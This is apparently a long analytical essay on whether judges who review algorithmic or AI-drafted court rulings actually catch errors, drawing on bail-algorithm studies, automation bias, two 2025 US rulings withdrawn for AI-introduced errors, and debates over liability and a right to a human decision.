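A mixed procedure might also appeal to people simply because it lies between two other options. Consumer researchers have long known that buyers tend to choose the middle option. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people who chose between two cameras split evenly. When the researchers added a third, much more expensive model, 57 percent chose the camera that was now in the middle. Similarly, a judge working alone can seem safe but slow, and software alone quick but risky, which makes a judge with software look like a sensible compromise. One person in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* chose a system because it had "both human and AI involved", and gave no other reason.

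If comparison produces this preference, it should weaken among people who see only one arrangement. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, each participant read about a single arrangement, and a full analysis by both official and algorithm still ranked highest. But participants may have compared what they read with a purely human procedure they imagined. A complete test would show the mixed procedure alone to some people and all the alternatives to others, and their experiment did only the first of these.

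The position between two extremes also can't explain why some mixtures of human and automated decision-making do better than others. In the same experiment, the version with little human involvement was a mixture too, but it did no better than a human alone. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* likewise reports a 2020 study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but purely human decisions still ranked higher.

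People may like a mix of human and AI decision-making because they want fewer errors, which is a better reason than a reflex to choose the middle option. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) thought that humans and AI had complementary strengths, and their approval of a system often depended on exactly what each would do and when.

The reflex to choose the middle option could still matter when a court offers people several. Suppose its website offers a tenant a judge in four months, software with a judge's review in two weeks, or software alone today. Many tenants might pick the review without asking what the judge does in it, so almost any human involvement would be enough to attract them. If the court then dropped the first choice, the review would become the slower, more cautious of the two remaining options and might lose some of its appeal, even though the review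 itself had not changed. Its popularity would therefore be poor evidence that tenants value the judge's work.

### What people are used to

Human judges may have an advantage because they are the only judges most people have known. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues expect some users to feel alienated when no human is involved, even where full automation is possible, which gives agencies and companies a reason to keep up the appearance of human involvement. They think this phase will pass, though perhaps slowly, because "Techno-cultural evolution takes time".

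Research on hearings cited by Chen and colleagues shows that people mind having no say more in societies and situations where they expect to have one. Similarly, a tenant who grew up seeing courtrooms on television may miss the judge because they expect one. Expectations could also explain why Horvath and colleagues found that the official's share made no clear difference to people who prefer apps, but those people may have cared less about officials before they owned a phone.

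If a human presence makes decisions easier to accept because it is familiar, its advantage should fade as people get used to automated decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that 42 percent of Americans in a 2018 Pew survey found it acceptable for a computer to score people up for parole, and that Kim and Peng found an aversion to AI judges in 2024. The two studies asked about different things, so they can't easily show whether the advantage has faded. The gap in Demir and colleagues' recent experiment is only weak evidence against a quick fade, because everyday use of chatbots doesn't give people experience of receiving rulings from them.

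A useful study would compare people who have had automated rulings with similar people who have not. The court would have to assign the automated rulings at random, because landlords who dislike the software may otherwise settle their disputes to avoid it, leaving only the contented ones to survey. The study would also have to follow the same people for some time, because an automated ruling might shock them at first but seem routine by the tenth.

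In the deposit dispute, landlords would gain experience with the software much faster than tenants. A company with 500 flats might have 40 disputes a year and soon treat the software like any other office system, while most tenants will have one such dispute in their lives or none. The human advantage could therefore disappear for landlords and persist for tenants, and an average over both groups would hide this. Experience can also make people less willing to accept the software. With an error rate of 8 percent, the company would receive about three wrong rulings a year, and it might remember those better than the 37 correct ones.

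If habit is the main reason, it matters more that the human is recognisable than that they contribute to the decision. A judge's name, a courtroom and a ruling in the traditional form might reassure the tenant while the software is new.

### What a wrong guess would cost

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and different ones can apply to different people. The landlord may want only a correct sum, while the tenant wants someone to listen. But the court has to decide what to pay for, and the costs differ widely. Auditing 500 claims to show that the software is accurate takes judges 500 hours. Listening to each of the 20,000 parties for fifteen minutes takes 5,000 hours, although lower-paid officers could do it. Having a judge really decide every claim takes 10,000 hours. Printing a name costs almost nothing, but the cost of answering the letters that follow depends on how many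 tenants write.

A court that misjudged why people want a human involved could spend 5,000 hours listening to people who mainly wanted fewer mistakes. Before committing, it could test the audit notice, the telephone call and the named judge on a few hundred randomly chosen claims each, and compare how often the parties pay, appeal or complain.

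## Does the human actually correct the machine?

The court could learn from payments, appeals and complaints how tenants and landlords react to a judge's involvement, but not whether the judge makes the rulings more accurate. The longest record of judges working with machine advice comes from bail hearings in the United States, where some courts have given judges computed risk scores since the mid-2000s. Before ruling, the judge sees a score that estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial.

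The scores in these bail studies come from simple formulas rather than language models, so the studies are partly out of date. Researchers can still check many of the decisions against what happened next, because they can see whether a released person came to court. No later event shows whether a judge in a deposit dispute was right that the scratches were old. However, that judge has to establish what already happened, while a bail judge has to predict what someone will do, and a person can be good at one and poor at the other.

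Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, and the legal scholar Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the change. The law had some effect at first, but more than half of that effect had disappeared by the start of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Judges often disregarded the scores, and nobody supervised how judges used them. They were also more likely to override a moderate score and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. The comparison can't establish whether each override was a mistake, but the racial difference is hard to defend as judges correcting errors.

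### A trial in Wisconsin

A better test hides the score from the judge in some cases and shows it in others. James Greiner, Kosuke Imai and their colleagues ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which a formula calculates from a person's age and criminal history. A second formula turns the score into a recommendation to demand cash bail or to release the person on a signature alone. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, which in effect randomised whether the judge saw the score. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, which the formula did not use.

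Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the first 1,891 cases. Judges' decisions differed from the formula's recommendation in 30 percent of cases when they did not see it and in just under 25 percent when they did. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed roughly one decision in eighteen. In about 70 percent of the disagreements, the formula called for cash bail and the judge released the person without it.

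The researchers counted two kinds of mistake to find out whether the judges decided better with the score. A judge could release someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or demand bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because nobody knows what the person would have done if the judge had decided differently.

Randomisation solves this problem. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would behave well if released. If the judges release 620 of these well-behaved people when they have the score and 600 when they don't, they must have demanded unnecessary bail from 20 fewer people when they had the score. That difference is the same whether the unknown number is 700 or 800.

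The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in either kind of mistake. Seeing the recommendation also did not make judges better at choosing when to reject it.

The comparison with the formula alone matters more to a court deciding whether it needs a judge. The formula alone decided no cases in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its performance. Even so, it would clearly have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judges did, especially from non-white people. Which system is better also depends on how bad each mistake is. When the risk was a violent crime, the judges did better if unnecessary bail counted at least about a third as much as a missed offence. When the risk was a missed court date, unnecessary bail had to count at least about 1.6 times as much. The researchers tried weights from one-hundredth to one hundred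 and never found evidence favouring the formula alone.

In Dane County, judges made better decisions than the machine alone, mainly by being less harsh. But they did about as well when they couldn't see its recommendation, so the county gained little from combining the two.

The results are interim, covering about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and come from one county. A weakness of the design is that a judge who sees scores in half of all cases may respond to them differently from one who sees them every day, or may begin to apply the formula's logic to the other half. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to scores in different ways, to examine how far these differences can distort a trial's estimate.

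Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts behind the score to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide each case. Its decisions required unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judges' did. This is a weak test of language models in general because Llama 3 is now old and received twelve facts about each person but not the police officer's account.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

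The most detailed study of overrides is much less favorable to judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and judges could override it for any reason. They did so in 18 percent of cases, detaining 12 percent of the people recommended for release and releasing 54 percent of those recommended for detention.

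A judge may override the algorithm because he or she wants to release more people, or fewer, than its designers did, which is a difference in policy rather than skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 people, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the city had instead released the 83 with the lowest risk scores.

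The judge had detained some of those 83 people, so the researchers couldn't observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used these lenient judges' cases to estimate how the detained people would have behaved.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the share of released people who missed a court date or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

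At the bail stage, the law in this city allows judges to consider only preventing misconduct, so an objection that they had other aims would be weak. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones. A stronger objection is that the judges had little chance to do well. They usually decided from a short report before the hearing. The hearing took place by video link, typically lasted less than five minutes and rarely included questions to the defendant. The study therefore measures how hurried judges perform, but a court that adopts sign-off to save time would also have hurried judges.

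This seems to contradict Dane County, where judges did better than the formula. The two studies involved different tools and judges, and they also made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as they stood, so recommending bail too often counted against the formula. Angelova and colleagues removed that disadvantage by matching the release rates, and tested only whether the algorithm was better at ranking people by risk. A tool could do well on that test even if its threshold for recommending bail were wrong.

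The distinction matters for deposits too. Suppose the software reliably separates badly damaged floors from worn ones but always awards landlords 20 percent too much. A judge who reduced every award would correct a real error, but the court could fix it once by adjusting the software. If the software confuses damage with wear in particular flats, only someone who looks at the photographs of those flats can correct the error.

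### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against the evidence. A reviewer may follow a bad recommendation and approve 600 euros when the invoices add up to 400. Or the reviewer may overlook something because the machine's output omits it, as with the missing photograph. The second error is harder to prevent with a warning, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

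Bail judges did not defer automatically. When they could see the recommendation, they departed from it in about a fifth to a quarter of cases, but they had difficulty choosing which recommendations to reject. We can't assume the same independence when a language model supplies a draft ruling. A judge given a bail score still has to make the decision, whereas a draft already contains the decision, the supporting facts and the reasons, so the judge can finish the case by leaving it unchanged.

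A judge may also follow a machine's recommendation to avoid blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright thinks that recommendations change how much blame a judge risks. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it, while a judge who released the defendant against the recommendation has to defend the choice alone.

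Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Public pressure made the judges more compliant, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so the decisions were not noticeably better.

In a court that uses sign-off, a judge could approve the deposit ruling with a click, but rejecting it would take longer because the judge would have to find the right sum and write new reasons. A judge with six minutes per file has a strong incentive to find the draft acceptable, even when paying full attention.

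A judge's attention is likely to decline when mistakes are rare. If the software gets 8 percent of its rulings wrong, the judge reads 11 or 12 good drafts for every bad one. If the error rate drops to 1 percent, the judge reads 99 good drafts for every bad one and has far less reason to expect a problem in the next file. The share of errors the judge catches could therefore fall as the software improves. The total number of bad rulings would probably still go down, but the judge would contribute less to the result.

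Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. In a German experiment by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before suggesting a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled the higher number suggested longer sentences, although they knew the number came from dice. A draft ruling should be at least as strong an anchor, because its figure looks reasoned. Suppose a judge would have awarded a landlord 200 euros after reading only the file. Given a draft that awards 600, the same judge might find it too high and settle on 450. A count of how often judges edit drafts would include this as a correction, even though the landlord still received 250 euros too much.

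### Whether oversight asks too much

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that these policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can do this, and that the evidence suggests they can't. He concludes that such policies fail to help and also do harm, because they make faulty tools look safe enough to adopt and leave the overseers to take the blame for them. This is the reasoning behind the proposal that courts should have to justify such tools before adopting them.

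Much of the bail research supports Green. Most of the 62 judges had all the formal power an overseer could want, and they made outcomes worse when they used it. Green's argument also explains why the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act may change little, since no law can make judges notice the missing photograph.

Angelova and colleagues found that 10 percent of the judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. The difference seems to have been that they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges attached far more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state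 address, and they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

So some people can do what Green says people can't. The two groups of judges had similar demographics, politics and years of experience. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The researchers call their evidence on the judges' behaviour suggestive, and it can't show that a weak judge would improve by copying a strong one.

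Other public employees may also hold useful information. Sarah Riley interviewed 74 people who work with pretrial risk scores in eight American jurisdictions, including the officers who prepare the scores and can override them. She points to research in which child-welfare caseworkers' overrides may have made decisions more accurate and reduced disparities. A caseworker who has spoken to the family knows things that no database contains. In a deposit dispute, a judge would have the same advantage only if they had spoken to the tenant rather than just read the software's summary.

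The reply therefore limits Green's argument more than it defeats it. It gives a court reason to keep reviewers who have information the machine lacks, but hardly any reason to keep those who see only the machine's output. A court also can't easily tell who its good reviewers are. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases per judge, which was enough to estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but most of their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rely on. A court that wanted to let only its best tenth of judges override the algorithm would often pick the wrong people.

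### Judges compared with language models

Research on language models has mostly compared their decisions with judges' decisions rather than asking judges to review a model's work. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges, who decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent (earlier rulings on the same point).

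Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges were more easily swayed by factors that the law treats as irrelevant. According to an article reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, this may be evidence of either the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom". The human results are also fragile, because the 31 judges were split among four versions of the case, with only about eight judges for each.

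The result makes it hard for a court that relies on review to tell whether review improves its rulings. Suppose GPT-4o drafts a ruling that follows precedent strictly, and the reviewing judge softens it because the defendant deserves sympathy. A lawyer who thinks precedent should decide the case will say the judge introduced an error, while someone who thinks a good judge shows mercy will call the change a correction. The bail studies could avoid this dispute because the law had defined the goal. Where people disagree about the right answer, an experiment alone cannot establish how often reviewers improve a draft.

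*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, used the judges' average sentence as the standard and measured how far each model's sentences differed from it. All the models' sentences differed less from that average than the judges' own did. The study suggests that, with the right instructions, models can sentence more accurately than judges by that standard.

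That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. A judge with an excellent reason for an unusual sentence would count as inaccurate under this standard. And if all the judges are too harsh on some offence, a model that imitates them will be too harsh as well but still look accurate. The result is better evidence about consistency than about accuracy. If a model's draft is already closer to the average sentence than a typical judge's would be, a judge who changes it will often make sentences less uniform, so the court needs some other reason to think the changes are improvements.

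Pakistan's trial comes closer to having judges and a language model work together, but the judges did not review finished drafts. The published results also don't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes the judges caught.

### Two rulings that nobody checked

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors from language models. After Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them, both described what had happened.

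Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion on 30 June in a lawsuit by investors against CorMedix, a pharmaceutical company. The opinion attributed quotations to earlier decisions that did not contain them, and reported that courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. According to Grassley (2025), it also quoted the defendants as having "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", but the cited source contains no such statement.

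In a letter to the office that administers the federal courts, Neals (2025) explained that a law student interning in his chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of both the chambers and the student's law school. Drafts normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but staff mistakenly entered an early draft on the court's record before any of this review.

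On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, his order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the state law, made factual statements that the record did not support and referred to four people who do not appear in the case. Wingate (2025) wrote in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft, which had gone out without the usual review. He attributed the mistakes, which he had at first called "clerical", to "a lapse in human oversight".

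By the judges' own accounts, the errors got through because their review never took place. Yet The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges had signed the rulings. Anyone who compared Wingate's order with the list of parties would have seen that it named the wrong people. Litigants who saw his name on it had good reason to think that he, or someone in his chambers, had made that comparison. The same could happen under a duty to edit every draft, like the one in Los Angeles, if a draft was issued before the judge opened it.

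The opposing lawyers pointed out the errors. CorMedix's counsel wrote to the court 22 days after the ruling, and Neals removed the ruling the next day. The state's lawyers reported the errors in the Mississippi order, and Wingate replaced it three days after issuing it. This supports the idea that the parties are good at finding mistakes, at least when they have lawyers and a lot at stake.

We can't estimate from two cases how often such errors get through, because we know only about those that somebody reported. These errors were also unusually easy to prove, since a reader can check a false quotation against its source in minutes. A reader has nothing to look up when the draft leaves out an argument without saying so.

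The remedies have a similar limit. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and tightened his chambers' review. In Wingate's chambers, a second law clerk now independently reviews every draft before it reaches the judge, and staff attach printed copies of every case it cites. Printed copies are a sensible defence against invented quotations but, like the links in the Los Angeles tool, they don't show what a draft omits.

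### Conditions that might help a reviewer

The research and the two withdrawn rulings suggest five conditions under which a reviewer is more likely to catch mistakes. The table covers what the studies above tested.

| Condition | What the evidence suggests | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Bail judges with hearings of under five minutes mostly made poor overrides | Not by varying the time |
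| Independent access to the file | The best bail judges seem to have used information the algorithm lacked | By experiment in medicine; in courts, only by comparing judges |
| Deciding before seeing the draft | Should prevent anchoring on the draft's result | Not in these studies |
| Authority to depart from the draft | All the bail judges had it, and most used it badly in the override study | Present in every bail study, but none varied it |
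| Feedback on errors | Judges may overreact to a single shocking case | Not as systematic feedback |

Of these conditions, courts are most likely to cut review time, because review is expensive. No study above gave some judges two minutes for review and others twenty. More time probably helps up to a point, if the judge spends it on the file rather than on rereading the software's summary.

Access to the file has the best support as an aid to correcting the machine. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and colleagues on radiologists, who were on average no more accurate with an algorithm's predictions unless they also received contextual information about the patient. A trial in four Utah counties could help to show whether the same is true of judges. *Triage Score* (2026) describes how judges in the trial decided on release from an online file, without a hearing, much as a small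 claim is decided on paper. The researchers could see everything that each judge saw, so they can compare that information with the judge's decision.

A judge who decides before seeing the software's draft can't anchor on it, and any disagreement between them is a sign that one has made a mistake. This saves less time, as does Judge Rodriguez's habit of deciding before he asks for a draft. A court could recover some of that time by asking the judge only for a sum and the two or three facts that matter most, and leaving the full reasons to the software. It could also require judges to decide first in only one file out of ten. That would not protect the other nine from anchoring, but the court would learn how much seeing the draft first changes its judges' decisions.

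The bail judges show that the authority to change a decision is not enough, and Albright's results suggest that formal authority can differ from practical authority. A judge who is allowed to reject a draft still has good reasons not to if rejecting it requires a form and approving it does not, or if the court publishes how many rulings each judge completes.

Most reviewers get little feedback, and what they get is one-sided. A bail judge hears when someone they released commits a crime, but never learns which of the people they jailed would have caused no trouble. A judge who approves a faulty deposit ruling hears about it only if somebody appeals. Courts could address this by planting drafts with known errors among the real ones and telling judges afterwards which they missed. This would also give judges a reason to stay alert, because any draft might contain a planted error.

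The same method could test the other conditions. If a court planted 200 faulty drafts and its judges caught 60, it could estimate their catch rate at 30 percent, give or take about six points, without waiting for appeals. It could then give some judges more time, the full file or a rule to decide first, to see whether they catch more. The court would also need a reliable way to keep the planted drafts from being issued, since both Neals's and Wingate's chambers issued drafts by mistake.

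## Is it right to use a human presence to win acceptance, and when could it be withdrawn?

A court that plants faulty drafts among the real ones may learn that its judges miss most of them. It could then give the judges more time, or it could change nothing, because tenants and landlords seem content as long as a judge's name appears under the ruling. Changing nothing costs less, but the court would then be employing its judges mainly to win acceptance.

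### The case for a visible judge

Courts rely on most people obeying them without force. Suppose the invented court orders 6,000 landlords a year to return money. If 95 percent pay unprompted, bailiffs have to pursue 300 landlords; if only 90 percent do, they have to pursue 600. In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, Crootof (2019) notes that people currently see human judges' decisions as more legitimate than algorithms' and suggests that this makes people more likely to comply with a human's ruling. No court experiment has tested this, but a tenant waiting for 2,000 euros has good reason to want the landlord to respect the ruling.

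Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that the law also protects appearances for their own sake, as when it requires American judges to step aside if they merely seem partial. This rule is a weaker precedent for a nominal reviewer than it seems, because when a judge steps aside, another judge decides the case, whereas a reviewer who signs a draft without reading it changes only how the decision looks.

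A better argument is that a human presence gives people time to get used to a new system. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that the appearance of human involvement can ease a move to full automation, and that this can justify maintaining that appearance in the short to medium term, but not permanently. During that time, people could come to judge the software by its record instead of by their first reaction to the idea, but only if they know which rulings it wrote. A landlord who receives 40 sound rulings and thinks judges wrote them learns to trust judges, and will know no more about the software when the court removes the judges' names than on the first day. This argument therefore supports having a judge who openly works alongside the software.

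A person can also be present without pretending to decide. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention an American family who were upset when a doctor told their relative over a robot's video screen that he did not have long to live. The doctor was real, but many people think such news calls for someone in the room. A court officer could sit down with a tenant who has lost, explain the software's ruling and help with the appeal form. If the officer makes clear that software decided the case, the tenant gets some human attention without being misled.

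### Misleading the parties and the public

A tenant who sees a judge's name on the ruling assumes that the judge weighed the evidence. Suppose the machine's summary left out the photograph from moving day and the judge read only the summary. The tenant then appeals on the ground that the judge gave the photograph too little weight. An appeal court that is reluctant to second-guess how judges weigh evidence may dismiss the complaint, even though nobody weighed the photograph. If the tenant had known how the court reached its decision, they would have asked whether the summary included the photograph.

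Courts could reply that they have never revealed exactly who does what, and litigants still appeal. Clerks draft rulings for judges, and American courts issue some opinions "per curiam", in the name of the whole court, without naming the judge who wrote them. But judges still decide the cases in which they issue per curiam opinions. The comparison with clerks is closer. It holds up well when the judge knows the file and supervises the clerk, but badly when the judge knows only what is in the draft.

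Designers can also make a machine's decision look more considered by delaying it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe software with a deliberate delay, added because users may distrust an instant answer. A court could similarly finish a ruling in four seconds and hold it back for two weeks. A tenant who was owed a deposit would then go without it for those two weeks just to make the ruling look more considered, which is hard to defend even if every ruling is correct.

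The public can be misled too. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that people may disagree about what to do when a machine makes the decisions but a human appears to. Some would like the court to admit that it has automated these cases and remove the human presence. Others would like a judge to take the decisions back. A third group might be happy for a machine to keep seeming human indefinitely, as some people might be with a robot that cares for the elderly. Voters can't debate these options for deposit claims if they believe that judges decide them.

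The error can also affect budgets. If the invented court reports that its judges issued 10,000 rulings in 1,000 hours, a finance ministry might conclude that judges now work ten times faster and cut the number of judges. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues warn that putting humans back into an automated process is expensive and goes against the interests of whoever automated it. By the time voters learned what had happened, the court might have too few judges left to reverse the change.

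The court can answer this objection fairly easily by publishing yearly totals, including how many drafts the software wrote, how long judges spent on them and how often judges changed the result. Legislators and journalists could then see how far automation had gone. But the totals would not help an individual tenant, who needs to know what happened to one photograph.

### Blame without control

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. One of his cases is the driver of a partly self-driving car, who needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control from the autopilot and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control, and so can do little about a sudden emergency. Wagner argues that the driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable if the car crashes.

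Wagner's example of police searches at borders is closer to a court. An algorithm flags air passengers as possible criminals, and an officer decides whether to search them. EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that officers ignore the algorithm's suggestions, partly because the police use the searches to find out whether the algorithm works. Yet the officers, not the software's developers, answer personally for a wrongful search.

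Madeleine Clare Elish, whom Crootof quotes, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In the invented court, a newspaper might discover that 560 rulings a year are wrong and print the names of the judges who signed them. The official who allowed six minutes a file and the company that built the software would probably get less attention. Blaming the judges would also not fix anything, because a court that replaced a judge would still have the same software and the same six minutes a file. Wagner similarly argues that rubber-stamping hides who is at fault and so leaves the automated system unchanged.

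Judges have more training and independence than border guards, and a judge who thinks six minutes is too little can refuse to sign. Someone must also answer to the tenant, and it would be strange to excuse a judge from responsibility for a ruling that only a judge can issue. These are good reasons to hold judges responsible for what they could have done, but they don't justify blaming a judge for missing a photograph that no careful person would have found in that time.

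Wagner proposes matching liability to control. He points to EU rules on reporting aviation incidents, which call for a "just culture" in which front-line staff are not punished for actions that are reasonable given their training and experience, but are still liable for gross negligence or wilful violations. A court could adopt the same rule. If a judge reported having approved a bad draft, the court would look for the cause in the software or the timetable and impose no penalty. It would still penalise a judge who approved drafts in batches without opening them.

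Wagner would also apply the rules for full automation to quasi-automated systems, so that institutions gain nothing by adding a powerless human. He proposes seven criteria for recognising such systems: the person's time, qualifications, liability, support, access to information and authority to change the result, and how far the person must adapt to the machine. The invented court's judges are well qualified and have the authority, but they are short of time. Wagner adds that the person should regularly change results. This is a poor measure for a court, because good software leaves even a perfect judge little to change. It would be fairer to measure how often judges reject planted errors.

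### Delegation in disguise

The case for giving each task wholly to the judge or wholly to the software was based on the risk that a nominal reviewer makes a court less careful about what it adopts. For example, suppose the legislature allows at most 3 percent of the invented court's rulings to be wrong. The software gets 8 percent wrong, so it would fail on its own. The court adds a judge and assumes that judges catch 70 percent of the errors, which would lower the error rate to 2.4 percent and bring the software within the limit. But the judges actually catch 30 percent, so the error rate is 5.6 percent and the court issues 560 wrong rulings a year, when the legislature meant to allow at most 300.

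Openly delegating decisions to an automated system would at least have required a law, and so a debate in the legislature, whereas introducing the system as a judge's assistant requires only a procurement contract. Because the judge formally decides every case, nobody has to admit that decisions have been delegated.

Still, full automation does not guarantee care, as the errors of Michigan's benefit-fraud system show. Delegating decisions to tested software under the guise of human review would have been much better. The danger comes from relying on a reviewer whose performance nobody has measured. A court can avoid it by testing software as if nobody were going to check its decisions, and treating any errors the judge catches as a bonus.

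That rule would exclude software that is too unreliable to work alone but very useful to an attentive judge. A court could make an exception where it has also measured how well its judges catch errors. If they catch 70 percent of planted errors, and keep doing so in later tests, the court can reasonably count that when deciding whether judge and software together are good enough.

### Would telling people the truth be enough?

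The court could answer the charge of deception by describing the judge's part exactly. It would attach a short note to each ruling, explaining that software wrote the draft, that a judge spent six minutes on it with access to the whole file, what share of planted errors judges caught last year, and how to get a full decision from a judge. A vaguer statement, such as "A judge has reviewed this decision", would not be enough, because it is true after six minutes or two hours, and many readers will imagine something closer to two hours. An average review time can also mislead if judges spend twenty minutes on some files and thirty seconds on the tenant's.

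The note would also help show whether people had accepted the procedure for what it is or because of a false belief about it. If they stop accepting it after reading the note, they had been relying on a false belief, and the court was wrong to benefit from it. Being honest might reduce acceptance less than courts fear. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, participants knew that the official usually relied on the algorithm alone, and they still rated that version about as fair, on average, as a human working unaided.

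But many people won't read the note. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention the long dispute over whether privacy policies tell people enough to make their consent real, and the same doubt could easily apply to a paragraph at the end of a ruling. A tenant who learns about the summary only when the ruling arrives can no longer point out what it omits, so the court should explain the judge's role when the tenant files the claim. Knowing that the judge's review was a formality doesn't help a tenant unless someone else has the power to change the result.

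Exact, early disclosure in plain words therefore answers the charge of deception. But it doesn't help a judge who takes the blame for the software's mistakes or make the software more accurate, so the procedure could still be a bad one.

### Is a human decision owed, however good the machine?

Suppose the software improves until it makes fewer mistakes than a careful judge. If courts need judges only to get rulings right, they could then replace the judges. Some people think litigants would still be entitled to a human decision.

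Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* traces the idea in European law to a French law of 1978, which said that a court decision involving an assessment of someone's conduct could not rest on automated processing of data describing the person's profile or personality. The law seems never to have affected machine learning, which was not in general use at the time. In the United States, Huq sees hints of such a right in the guarantee of a jury in criminal trials. If a judge may not take over the jury's role, presumably a machine may not either.

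Huq, a law professor in Chicago, considers four grounds for a general right to have a human make the state's decisions. Humans might be more accurate. The people affected might need to take part and receive reasons. Machines might decide in a flawed way, by failing to reason or by treating people as members of a group. Or automation might harm society as a whole, for instance by giving more power to those who already have it. He concludes that none of these grounds is enough to justify such a right.

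His discussion of group evidence is the most relevant to the deposit dispute. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, in another room, infers from this that the screen is blue now. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both beliefs may be reasonable, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been green.

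Software could decide disputes over floor damage by ruling for landlords who have repair invoices, because such landlords are right nine times in ten. A tenant who had taken great care of the floor would lose just like one who had ruined it. Huq grants that such rulings fail to deter bad behaviour, since behaving well doesn't change the result. He replies that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's, and that governments mostly use machine learning to predict things, not to establish past facts. This reply is weak in a deposit case, which is about a past fact, and the careful tenant has an obvious personal interest in a ruling that depends on what they did. But the tenant needs a decision based on photographs of the floor, and software could in principle provide one.

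Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality, though he admits the details need more work. In the deposit dispute, a tenant could demand proof that the court had tested the software on disputes like theirs, and could challenge the ruling if it hadn't.

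Huq gives one example in which relying on human judgment did harm and another in which it helped. The city of Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions and found far fewer of them. In Arkansas, a woman named Catherine Taylor was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. Both cases are about accuracy, however, so neither shows what people are owed when the machine is more accurate than the human.

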